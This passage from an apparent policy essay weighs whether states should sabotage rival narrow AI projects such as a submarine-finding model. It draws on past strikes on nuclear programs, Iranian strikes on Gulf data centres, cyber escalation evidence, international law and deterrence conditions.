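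Secrecy makes it harder to keep backups, because every extra person who knows the method might reveal it. The most secretive projects are therefore likely to be the most fragile, but they are also the hardest to find. A navy may keep its only expert, archive and scoring program in one building until the first attack. It will then probably pay for duplicates of all three, so a second attack will achieve much less.

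## What past attacks on weapons programs achieved

Nuclear programs offer the best evidence on whether a project recovers from a physical attack, because states have been attacking them since the Second World War. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons.

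A later survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Most happened during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Several governments considered an attack and held back, including Egypt (against Israel in 1967), the Soviet Union (against South Africa in the 1970s) and the United States (against North Korea in 1994). Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute.

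Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before and when the target was highly authoritarian. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally stop a state that felt seriously threatened, though it mattered in some cases. India, for example, worried about condemnation. None of the targets in the data could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these findings may not apply to AI projects in nuclear-armed states.

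### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Iran had bombed it the previous September without doing much damage. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have used the reactor to build several bombs.

The raid may have created the weapons program it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that it triggered a covert program that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program wasted a lot of effort, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting before the raid, political support for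 a weapon was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to making one. France could also have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq misusing the reactor.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, and for how long, therefore depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Saddam had been determined to get plutonium from Osirak, the raid probably gained Israel several years. If he would have let the work continue without clear direction, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes the second case seem more likely, although Saddam might have become more interested in a bomb during the long war with Iran even without the raid.

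The covert program was also harder to bomb. When the United States attacked Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were. Ending the program required Iraq's defeat in the war and intrusive inspections.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy militarily, but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or a public justification. Few leaders condemned the Israeli raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins. Israel did not officially admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

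There is no good estimate of the delay, but Syria does not seem to have rebuilt the reactor before the Assad government fell in December 2024, more than 17 years after the raid. The raid is probably only part of the reason, since a civil war began in 2011 and Syria had depended heavily on foreign help. Still, the raid is the most successful of the well-known cases.

### Why the United States did not attack China

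President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how his administration looked for ways to prevent it. Officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, discussed a commando raid with Taiwan, and asked the military for a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons. The plan needed a great many flights, which is probably why the Joint Chiefs of Staff also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

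In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared four options:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- Agents already inside China could have attacked the sites, but the United States had none available.
- A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by parachute, could do great damage to a plant but not destroy it.

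Johnson estimated that a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He had concluded in an earlier study that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious and that its bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, so the delay didn't seem worth the risk.

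On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that it would be better to let China test its bomb than to make an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson agreed. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. Johnson was also campaigning for election that year as the candidate of peace.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had been watching a suspected reactor at Baotou, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. The uranium plant at Lanzhou had been producing suitable material since January, although Robert Johnson's study described it as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

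Some officials remained alarmed. In 1965 the US Navy predicted that China would have a basic submarine-launched missile within a few years, and proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch one from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined by attacking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early assessment that they had set it back by "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025).

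Later estimates were somewhat more favourable. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026) reported that before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would need about nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added three to nine months. The figures describe how long Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and US agencies say it stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

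The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran may still have the uranium it had already enriched. Inspectors cannot account for about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed. American strikes had mostly hit conventional forces, and much of the nuclear material was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

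Iran's nuclear program has meanwhile become harder to monitor. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

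Construction has also moved underground. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried Iranian site, in 2026 than at any earlier time. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reported that Western intelligence had watched centrifuges going into the mountain since the autumn of 2025. An attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside, more American bunker-busting bombs, and aim accurate to within metres. *Trump threatens Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that in November Trump was still threatening to hit the site while negotiators met in Doha.

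### When an attack speeds up a program

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited attacks may halt a program for a while but can also drive it underground, and that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. Iraq did try harder after the attack on Osirak. By a widely quoted estimate, its nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the next decade. It is too early to say what Iran will do, but Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening Iran's case for building a bomb.

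A simple calculation shows how much extra effort would cancel out the damage. Suppose a project has R years of work left at its present pace, and an attack destroys L years of work. If the owner responds by multiplying its effort by g, the project now needs

$$\frac{R+L}{g}$$

years. The attack causes a delay only if L is greater than (g − 1)R. With five years of work left and three destroyed, a government that doubles its effort finishes in four years, a year earlier than it would have without the attack. If it increases its effort by only 20%, it finishes in about six years and eight months, which is a delay of 20 months.

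An attack on a narrow AI project's hardware destroys so little that the project can often make up the lost time with a little more effort. If a submarine-finding project has two years of work left and loses a month, a 5% increase in effort more than makes up for it. For a team of 20, that could mean hiring one more engineer.

The formula assumes that extra effort produces extra progress, which isn't always true. Iraq's larger program was very inefficient, partly because it was secret. Hiring more engineers would also do little to replace lost recordings of a rival's submarines.

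### Would a narrow AI project be as easy to attack?

Iraq and Syria were attractive targets because each had one visible bottleneck, was weaker than Israel, and could do little to retaliate. China in 1964 and Iran were harder targets, and an AI project in a nuclear-armed great power would be harder still in most respects.

| Target | Bottleneck | Strength compared with the attacker | Means of retaliation |
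|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Weaker | Limited, with Iraq already at war with Iran |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Weaker | Limited |
| China, 1964 (not attacked) | Several sites, not all understood | Much weaker | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Several plants and a movable stock of uranium | Weaker | Missiles and control of the Strait of Hormuz |
| Narrow AI project in a great power | Perhaps rare recordings or a few experts | Possibly equal or stronger | Nuclear weapons |

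A reactor like Osirak takes years to build and cannot be copied. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium are a better comparison for AI, because Iran could move them before the bombers came, so the strikes achieved much less. A trained model is far easier to move than that. In a submarine-finding system, the network of seabed microphones is probably the closest equivalent to Osirak, because it is expensive, fixed in place and hard to replace. But attacking it would mean attacking a working military system, which is a more serious step than sabotaging research.

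In the successful attacks on nuclear programs, as with Stuxnet, the attacker was mostly the stronger state. The United States could likewise be much stronger than the owner of a narrow AI project, but many of the states with most to fear from an American AI system that finds submarines are weaker than the United States.

Retaliation is the biggest difference. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported new American assessments that the war had given Iran a better understanding of this leverage and the limits of American pressure. Governments have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. In Fuhrmann's survey, however, only Iraq carried out such an attack, firing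 Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missing.

In 1964 the United States decided against attacking China's nuclear program, even though it had overwhelming nuclear superiority and China had no nuclear weapons. It would presumably be even more reluctant to bomb a Chinese laboratory now that China has them. But a project that could expose American missile submarines would be more frightening than China's first bomb, since Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with that bomb. This evidence also concerns only bombing and commando raids. Quiet sabotage has been less likely to bring retaliation, as Stuxnet showed.

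### The selection problem

States tend to attack weapons programs where success looks likely, so the historical success rate is a poor guide to how attacks on other programs would go. For example, an attack might have an 80% chance of success against each of three small, exposed programs and a 20% chance against each of seven others. If governments attack only the first three, historians will find a success rate of about 80%. The average chance across all ten programs is 38%, and a government that relied on the historical rate to plan an attack on one of the seven harder targets would overestimate its chances fourfold.

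The success rate leaves out cases like China. American planners expected an attack on China's weapons program to be incomplete and its effects temporary, so the United States didn't attack, and the case wasn't counted as a failure. Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks that governments considered but rejected. This helps explain when states attack, but we can't tell from it how the rejected attacks would have turned out.

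Fear partly offsets this bias, since a state that feels sufficiently threatened may attack a difficult target, as the United States and Israel did in Iran. Selection can also make attacks look worse than they are. If states mostly attack governments determined to get the bomb, those governments would often have expanded their programs anyway. This applies less to Iraq, whose program lacked direction before the raid.

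The evidence on covert sabotage is even less complete. Successful operations may stay secret for decades, as fast16 did for about 20 years. Failed ones may also stay secret if the victim never noticed them, so nobody knows whether successes or failures are more common.

### Is a delay worth having?

Someone who favours sabotage could accept all this and reply that even a temporary delay may give the attacker enough time to prepare a defence. Robert Johnson's four or five years of delay seemed too little to justify attacking China, but a navy might value even one extra year to learn how to hide its submarines.

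How much a delay helps depends on how close the defence is to being ready. Suppose a rival's submarine finder will work in two years and a navy needs three years to develop decoys that fool it. The navy's submarines would be exposed for a year, and a one-year delay would prevent that. If the only defence is a new class of submarine that takes 12 years, the same delay would reduce the exposure from ten years to nine. A one-month delay, which is all that destroying a few dozen chips might achieve, would make little difference in either case.

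The attacker also has to use the time an attack gains. The Belfer Center warns that attacks on nuclear facilities can create a false sense of security. The June 2025 strikes on Iran added roughly half a year to the time it needed to build a bomb, and a second war began eight months later. Negotiations had still not settled the dispute by November 2026, when International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. US agencies had judged in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

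An attack can even delay the defence it was meant to allow time for. A navy designing decoys for its submarines may depend on a spy inside the rival's project. If sabotage delays the rival's model by a month, but the rival then tightens its security and catches the spy, the decoys might be six months late. The submarines would then be exposed for five months longer than without the sabotage.

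## Escalation from attacks on dual-use infrastructure

Sabotage that usefully delays a rival's project may still not be worthwhile if it starts a larger conflict. That risk depends partly on what else the attack disrupts. A navy might train its submarine-detection model on rented computers in a data centre that also handles hospital records, bank payments and military supply orders. A saboteur who cuts the building's power stops all of them. The victim then has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the attack was aimed only at the model or was the start of a war.

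### Entanglement

James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, studied an older version of this problem in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He argued that a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China could accidentally turn nuclear, because non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten systems used in both conventional and nuclear war. He calls this entanglement. For example, a satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also detect conventional ones. An enemy could have an ordinary military reason to blind the satellite, but doing so would also damage its owner's nuclear warning system.

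Acton describes three ways such damage could lead to nuclear use. A state that is losing its ability to command its nuclear forces might fire them while it still can, which strategists call crisis instability. A state might also mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Finally, a state might plan to limit the harm from a nuclear war by destroying some enemy missiles before launch or shooting them down in flight. That plan requires working satellites and radars, so losing some of them could persuade the state to act before its "damage-limitation window" closes.

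*For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Weapons that can reach command systems, including cyberweapons, are improving. The United States relies more on equipment with both nuclear and conventional uses, and Russia and China probably do too. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups. And all three countries plan to attack dual-use equipment in a conventional war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks an enemy might dismiss it as bluster.

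His simplest remedy is to make officials aware of the problem, so that they consider an innocent explanation before they respond. This may be difficult. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they believe escalation would be deliberate. Someone who believes that is more likely to assume an accident was deliberate.

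Attacks on command systems are also tempting. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* points out that in a crisis, a limited or reversible cyberattack on a rival's command network lets a state privately show the rival that it is willing to run risks. The attack also gives the state a military advantage if the crisis gets worse. But the victim can't be sure that the attack will stay limited.

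### From satellites to commercial clouds

Applying Acton's argument to the commercial cloud, in which companies rent out computing power, extends it beyond the military systems he wrote about, such as radars and satellites. Civilian and military uses of the cloud overlap heavily. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the Pentagon has a $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, hosts the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud.

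The overlap between military and civilian use extends to AI. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. AWS data centres also serve banks and delivery apps.

Nuclear launch orders presumably travel over separate networks, so a commercial cloud is less entangled with nuclear forces than an early-warning satellite is. But a government in a nuclear crisis also needs intelligence and supplies, and it would notice if the computers handling them failed.

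A cloud is harder to attack selectively than a satellite. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or of where each client's work runs, and they can move that work between sites. A saboteur might learn that a navy rents computers in a building and still not know what else is running there that day. The victim may not immediately know what it has lost either.

How the victim reads the attack depends heavily on what it already believed. Let p be the chance, in its view, that the rival is about to launch a major attack. Let a be the chance of seeing this particular damage if that is true, and b the chance of seeing it otherwise, for instance because of limited sabotage. After the damage, the victim should put the chance of a major attack at

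$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose the chance of losing a cloud site with military customers is 50% if a major attack is coming (a) and 5% if not (b). In calm times, when the victim puts the chance of a major attack (p) at 2%, losing the site raises that estimate to 17%. In a crisis, when p is already 20%, the estimate rises to 71%. Sabotage that would pass as a nuisance in calm times could therefore look like the start of a war during a crisis.

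If the navy's model had its own building, with no other military work inside, losing that building would be much weaker evidence about the rival's wider plans. If *a* were 10% instead of 50%, the estimate in a crisis would be 33%.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that had begun in February, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. These were the first known military strikes to disrupt a major American technology company's data centres. AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026). Firefighting also caused water damage.

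The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that the damage disrupted services for businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre stopped working, and the bank sent customers with urgent business to its branches. Kahn reports that payments, delivery apps and business software also failed.

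More attacks followed, with less independent confirmation. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again in late March, and Amazon urged customers to move their workloads out of the affected regions. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* described another reported strike around the beginning of April. Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility but didn't name the company, and Amazon declined to comment.

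In September AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). It also could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in the worst-hit of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate from the others so that one fire or power cut does not stop them all. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

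Most customers of the AWS data centres hit by Iranian strikes had already resumed work elsewhere. AWS said they had restored backups or copied whatever data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Bombing a shared data centre might therefore do little to delay a narrow AI project, because a navy with a copy of its model in another country would be back at work quickly. The lasting losses would fall on other customers who had kept everything in one place, such as a small business with no backup.

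After the Iranian attacks, the UAE's central bank temporarily let banks use foreign data centres, despite the country's usually strict rules about keeping customer data within its borders, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). The UAE is also rethinking a planned 5-gigawatt AI complex, one of the largest outside the United States. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, said that the single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned.

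### Did the strikes widen the war?

Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the buildings were used for any military work. It suggests Iran also wanted to scare off investors, hurt American companies and disrupt ordinary life. By early March, nobody had said publicly whether the strikes had affected US military computing.

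These strikes provide little evidence about whether an attack on a data centre in peacetime would start a war, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran. A claim from July is more relevant. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the data hub with cruise missiles, in response to an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Neither Amazon nor Bahraini or American officials had responded when the report appeared.

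If the claim is true, an attack on a nuclear site in Iran led to an attack on an American company's cloud in Bahrain. A state whose submarine-detection project was sabotaged might also retaliate against large commercial data centres, because their addresses are often public, while the saboteur's naval laboratories could be secret or well guarded. The country hosting the data centres may have had no part in the sabotage.

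### Why building far from cities helps less

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building AI data centres far from cities, following the Cold War superpowers' practice of putting missile silos far from large towns. They also hope that inspections will keep data centres that only run consumer AI services from being attacked. This approach makes sense for a superintelligence project, which may need a whole site to itself.

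A narrow project is more likely to share its site with unrelated work. It might occupy a few racks in a naval laboratory in a port city, or a small part of a commercial site. Suppose a navy rented 200 of the 199,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Google's site in Nebraska. Taking the site offline would idle almost 1,000 times as much other computing capacity as the attacker wanted to stop. Winter-Levy, quoted by Kahn, says that destroying some of the cooling equipment can shut down a whole data centre, so the attacker would not need to hit the computers directly.

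The navy could move the project to the desert, but a small guarded building on its own might attract more attention than an office in a city. A site outside a city can also still be close to military targets. The UAE's planned campus is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. A missile aimed at the computers could easily look like one aimed at the base. The risk of nuclear escalation probably depends more on what a data centre is connected to than on how many people live nearby.

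Spreading a project across several sites makes it harder to destroy, but a determined attacker then has to strike more places. If each strike has a 5% chance of killing bystanders or disabling something the victim considers vital, ten strikes have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once.

Giving the project its own building, power and network would do more to prevent a misunderstanding, but it would also make the project easier to find and hit. A government that fears sabotage may prefer to leave its sonar model in a busy commercial data centre, where an attack would cause an outcry. Lonergan notes that private companies can have different interests from their governments, so the cloud company might object.

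### Do cyberattacks escalate?

A saboteur could avoid much of this by corrupting the navy's files instead of attacking the building. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks of this kind to cause little diplomatic trouble, and past cases mostly support them. In 2017, for example, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia, and Washington imposed sanctions and eventually charged six Russian officers. In 2021, the United States expelled ten diplomats and imposed more sanctions after a Russian spying campaign that exploited software from the company SolarWinds.

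There are exceptions. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking didn't start the violence.

Survey evidence also supports this. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their government should respond to attacks that had comparable effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that people hesitate to cross. By this logic, hackers who burned down a sonar laboratory would provoke less public anger than a missile that did the same. However, survey respondents have less information than a president and aren't responsible for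 the decision.

### The wargame evidence

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with another of equal strength. The wargame had two scenarios, one more intense than the other.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit, a way into the enemy's nuclear command network, and also knew of a vulnerability in its own. The second had only the exploit, the third had only the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The researchers then looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, attacked the enemy's nuclear forces by other means, or gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines.

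The researchers found that fear put no immediate pressure on the vulnerable teams to use nuclear weapons, although they had expected it might make those teams strike first. They were more worried about the teams with an exploit, because access to the enemy's network made players overconfident and more inclined to attack its nuclear forces and put their own on alert. Vulnerable teams tended to trust that they could fix the problem by delegating or automating launch authority, which raises the risk of an accidental launch.

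This result complicates both sides of the argument about narrow AI. A submarine finder resembles the exploit because it gives its owner an advantage against an enemy's nuclear forces, so the game supports the fear that the owner would become overconfident. But a state that has broken into the submarine finder also has an exploit, and might become just as overconfident about what it could do next.

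Secret access to a network may not last. Schneider and colleagues cite Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that this creates a commitment problem. A state can't prove it has access without giving the other side a chance to close it, so it may be tempted to use the access while it still works. In a crisis, a navy's routine software update could push a saboteur to act sooner than planned.

### Why the reassuring evidence may not carry over

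Hackers who damage companies, banks or even power plants don't normally threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed state, but an attack on a program linked to its nuclear forces might seem to do so. A navy that caught intruders in its classified network might think war was coming, whether they were spies or saboteurs. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attacking nuclear command networks in a crisis could cause organisational breakdown and miscalculation. A saboteur who meant to damage only the AI model could accidentally cause some of the same confusion.

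The record also has the same selection problem as past attacks on weapons programs, since governments may have rejected the most dangerous cyber operations. And many of the known operations took place when the attacker and the target were not in a serious crisis.

There are too few comparable cases to show that the risk of war is low. If each operation had a 1% chance of starting a war, 300 comparable operations would still all pass without one about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly 300 such cases to be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%. There may well have been that many ordinary cyberattacks. But only a few known ones, such as Stuxnet and fast16, were aimed at nuclear programs, and the most likely target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons. By the same calculation, five operations without a war would be compatible with a risk of up to 45%.

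In the earlier illustration, sabotaging a modest narrow project was sensible if the risk of nuclear war was 1%, but sabotaging even the most frightening project was foolish if the risk was 10%. For programs tied to nuclear forces, we can't tell from the historical evidence whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

The wargame provides only limited evidence. If its teams were evenly divided, each group had about 29 teams, which is too few to measure a rare decision accurately. Even if none of the 29 used nuclear weapons, the true rate of nuclear use could be nearly 10%. The players also knew that nobody would die. The finding about overconfidence is still useful, because planners who consider only how frightened the victim will be may overlook what their own leaders might be tempted to do after a success.

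### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, limits which buildings a state may attack in wartime. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building has a military use, the attacker must presume that it doesn't. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, though many of its rules also bind them as customary law.

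A naval laboratory would usually pass both tests. A commercial data centre is civilian by default, but can become a military objective if armed forces use it. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so a model that doesn't work yet could count. The attacker would still need a definite advantage, and a guess that the model might be useful one day probably isn't enough. RUSI notes that armies can't reliably tell whether, or how much, an enemy is using a particular commercial site.

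If the data centre qualifies, the attack must also be proportionate. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Patients' deaths clearly count if they result from a hospital losing its records. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a broken banking app counts, since the protocol refers to death, injury and damage to civilian objects. RUSI includes outages and lost data in the harm, and argues that even confirmed American or Israeli military work at the Gulf sites would not necessarily have justified attacking them.

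Backups affect the legal balance as well. If a navy could restore its model from a copy within a month, destroying the data centre would gain the attacker little, so less civilian harm would be enough to make the attack unlawful. The protocol also requires states to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, as far as feasible. Hiding a submarine-finding model among hospitals' computers would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but the attacker would still have its own duty to spare civilians.

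### Self-defence against something that doesn't exist yet

These rules govern how a state fights, while the United Nations Charter governs whether it may attack at all in peacetime. The Charter bans the use of force against other states but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this right covers an attack that is about to happen. The traditional standard for such cases comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

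An unfinished submarine-detection system is far from an imminent attack, because its builders still have to make it work, the navy has to deploy it, and the government has to decide to attack. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

Some governments and lawyers now interpret imminence more flexibly. In 2017 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of relevant factors that included whether there would be other opportunities to act effectively. A threatened state could argue that its last chance comes before the model is finished, because afterwards the rival could copy it to dozens of places. But the state would still need evidence that the rival is planning an attack, because if having the means were enough, a state could lawfully attack any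 rival that built a new missile.

The saboteur would also struggle to justify the attack as a response to an unlawful act. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted limits. Unless a treaty forbids it, a navy may therefore build the best submarine-detection model it can. Secretly corrupting that model's training data might not count as a use of force banned by the UN Charter. It would probably still violate the other country's sovereignty, although Britain doubts that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber operations.

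Self-defence also has to be necessary, so a country that could still protect its submarines with decoys or new patrol routes would struggle to show that it had to attack a laboratory. Without such options, it would have a stronger case, but it would still have to show that an attack on it was coming.

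## Would the threat of sabotage deter, and would it be stable?

States could keep sabotaging each other's narrow AI projects without deterring anyone from pursuing them. After Stuxnet came to light in 2010, Iran had good reason to expect more sabotage, but it went on enriching uranium. The case for threatening narrow projects assumes both that states will sabotage dangerous projects and that governments expecting this will decide not to start them. Evidence for the first claim doesn't necessarily support the second. Constant sabotage would suggest that the threat had failed to deter.

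### Seven conditions for deterrence

In April 2025 MIRI drew up a checklist from earlier work on deterrence, including Mazarr's, and applied it to MAIM. A threat should work if it meets seven conditions:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out the threat.
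5. The rival believes that the state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

MIRI concluded that MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, above all the need for a red line that states can monitor. Deterrence would meet some of the conditions more easily for a submarine-detection program than for superintelligence, and others less easily.

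### Drawing a line around a submarine finder

It is hard for a navy to draw a line that its rival can't avoid and that the navy can also monitor. The navy could forbid the rival to develop any system that reliably tracks its missile submarines. The rival could not build the dangerous system without crossing that line, but the navy could hardly tell when it had been crossed, because that depends on how well software performs on a classified network. If the navy instead forbade something visible, such as new seabed microphones near its bases, the rival could comply and write better software for the microphones it already has.

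General AI has a different version of this problem. MIRI worries that a system doing acceptable work, such as writing software on its own, might need little further development to become a decisive weapon, leaving rivals very little time to react. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Reacting late matters less with a system that finds submarines, because the threatened navy can still use decoys after the system enters service. But in both cases a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response, which MIRI calls "salami slicing".

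For AI that finds submarines, a state could draw the line at "Do not track our missile submarines", which is much clearer than a ban on destabilizing AI projects. However, a more precise line could give away secrets. If a navy threatened to respond once its rival could hear its submarines at 20 kilometres, the rival would learn roughly how quiet they were.

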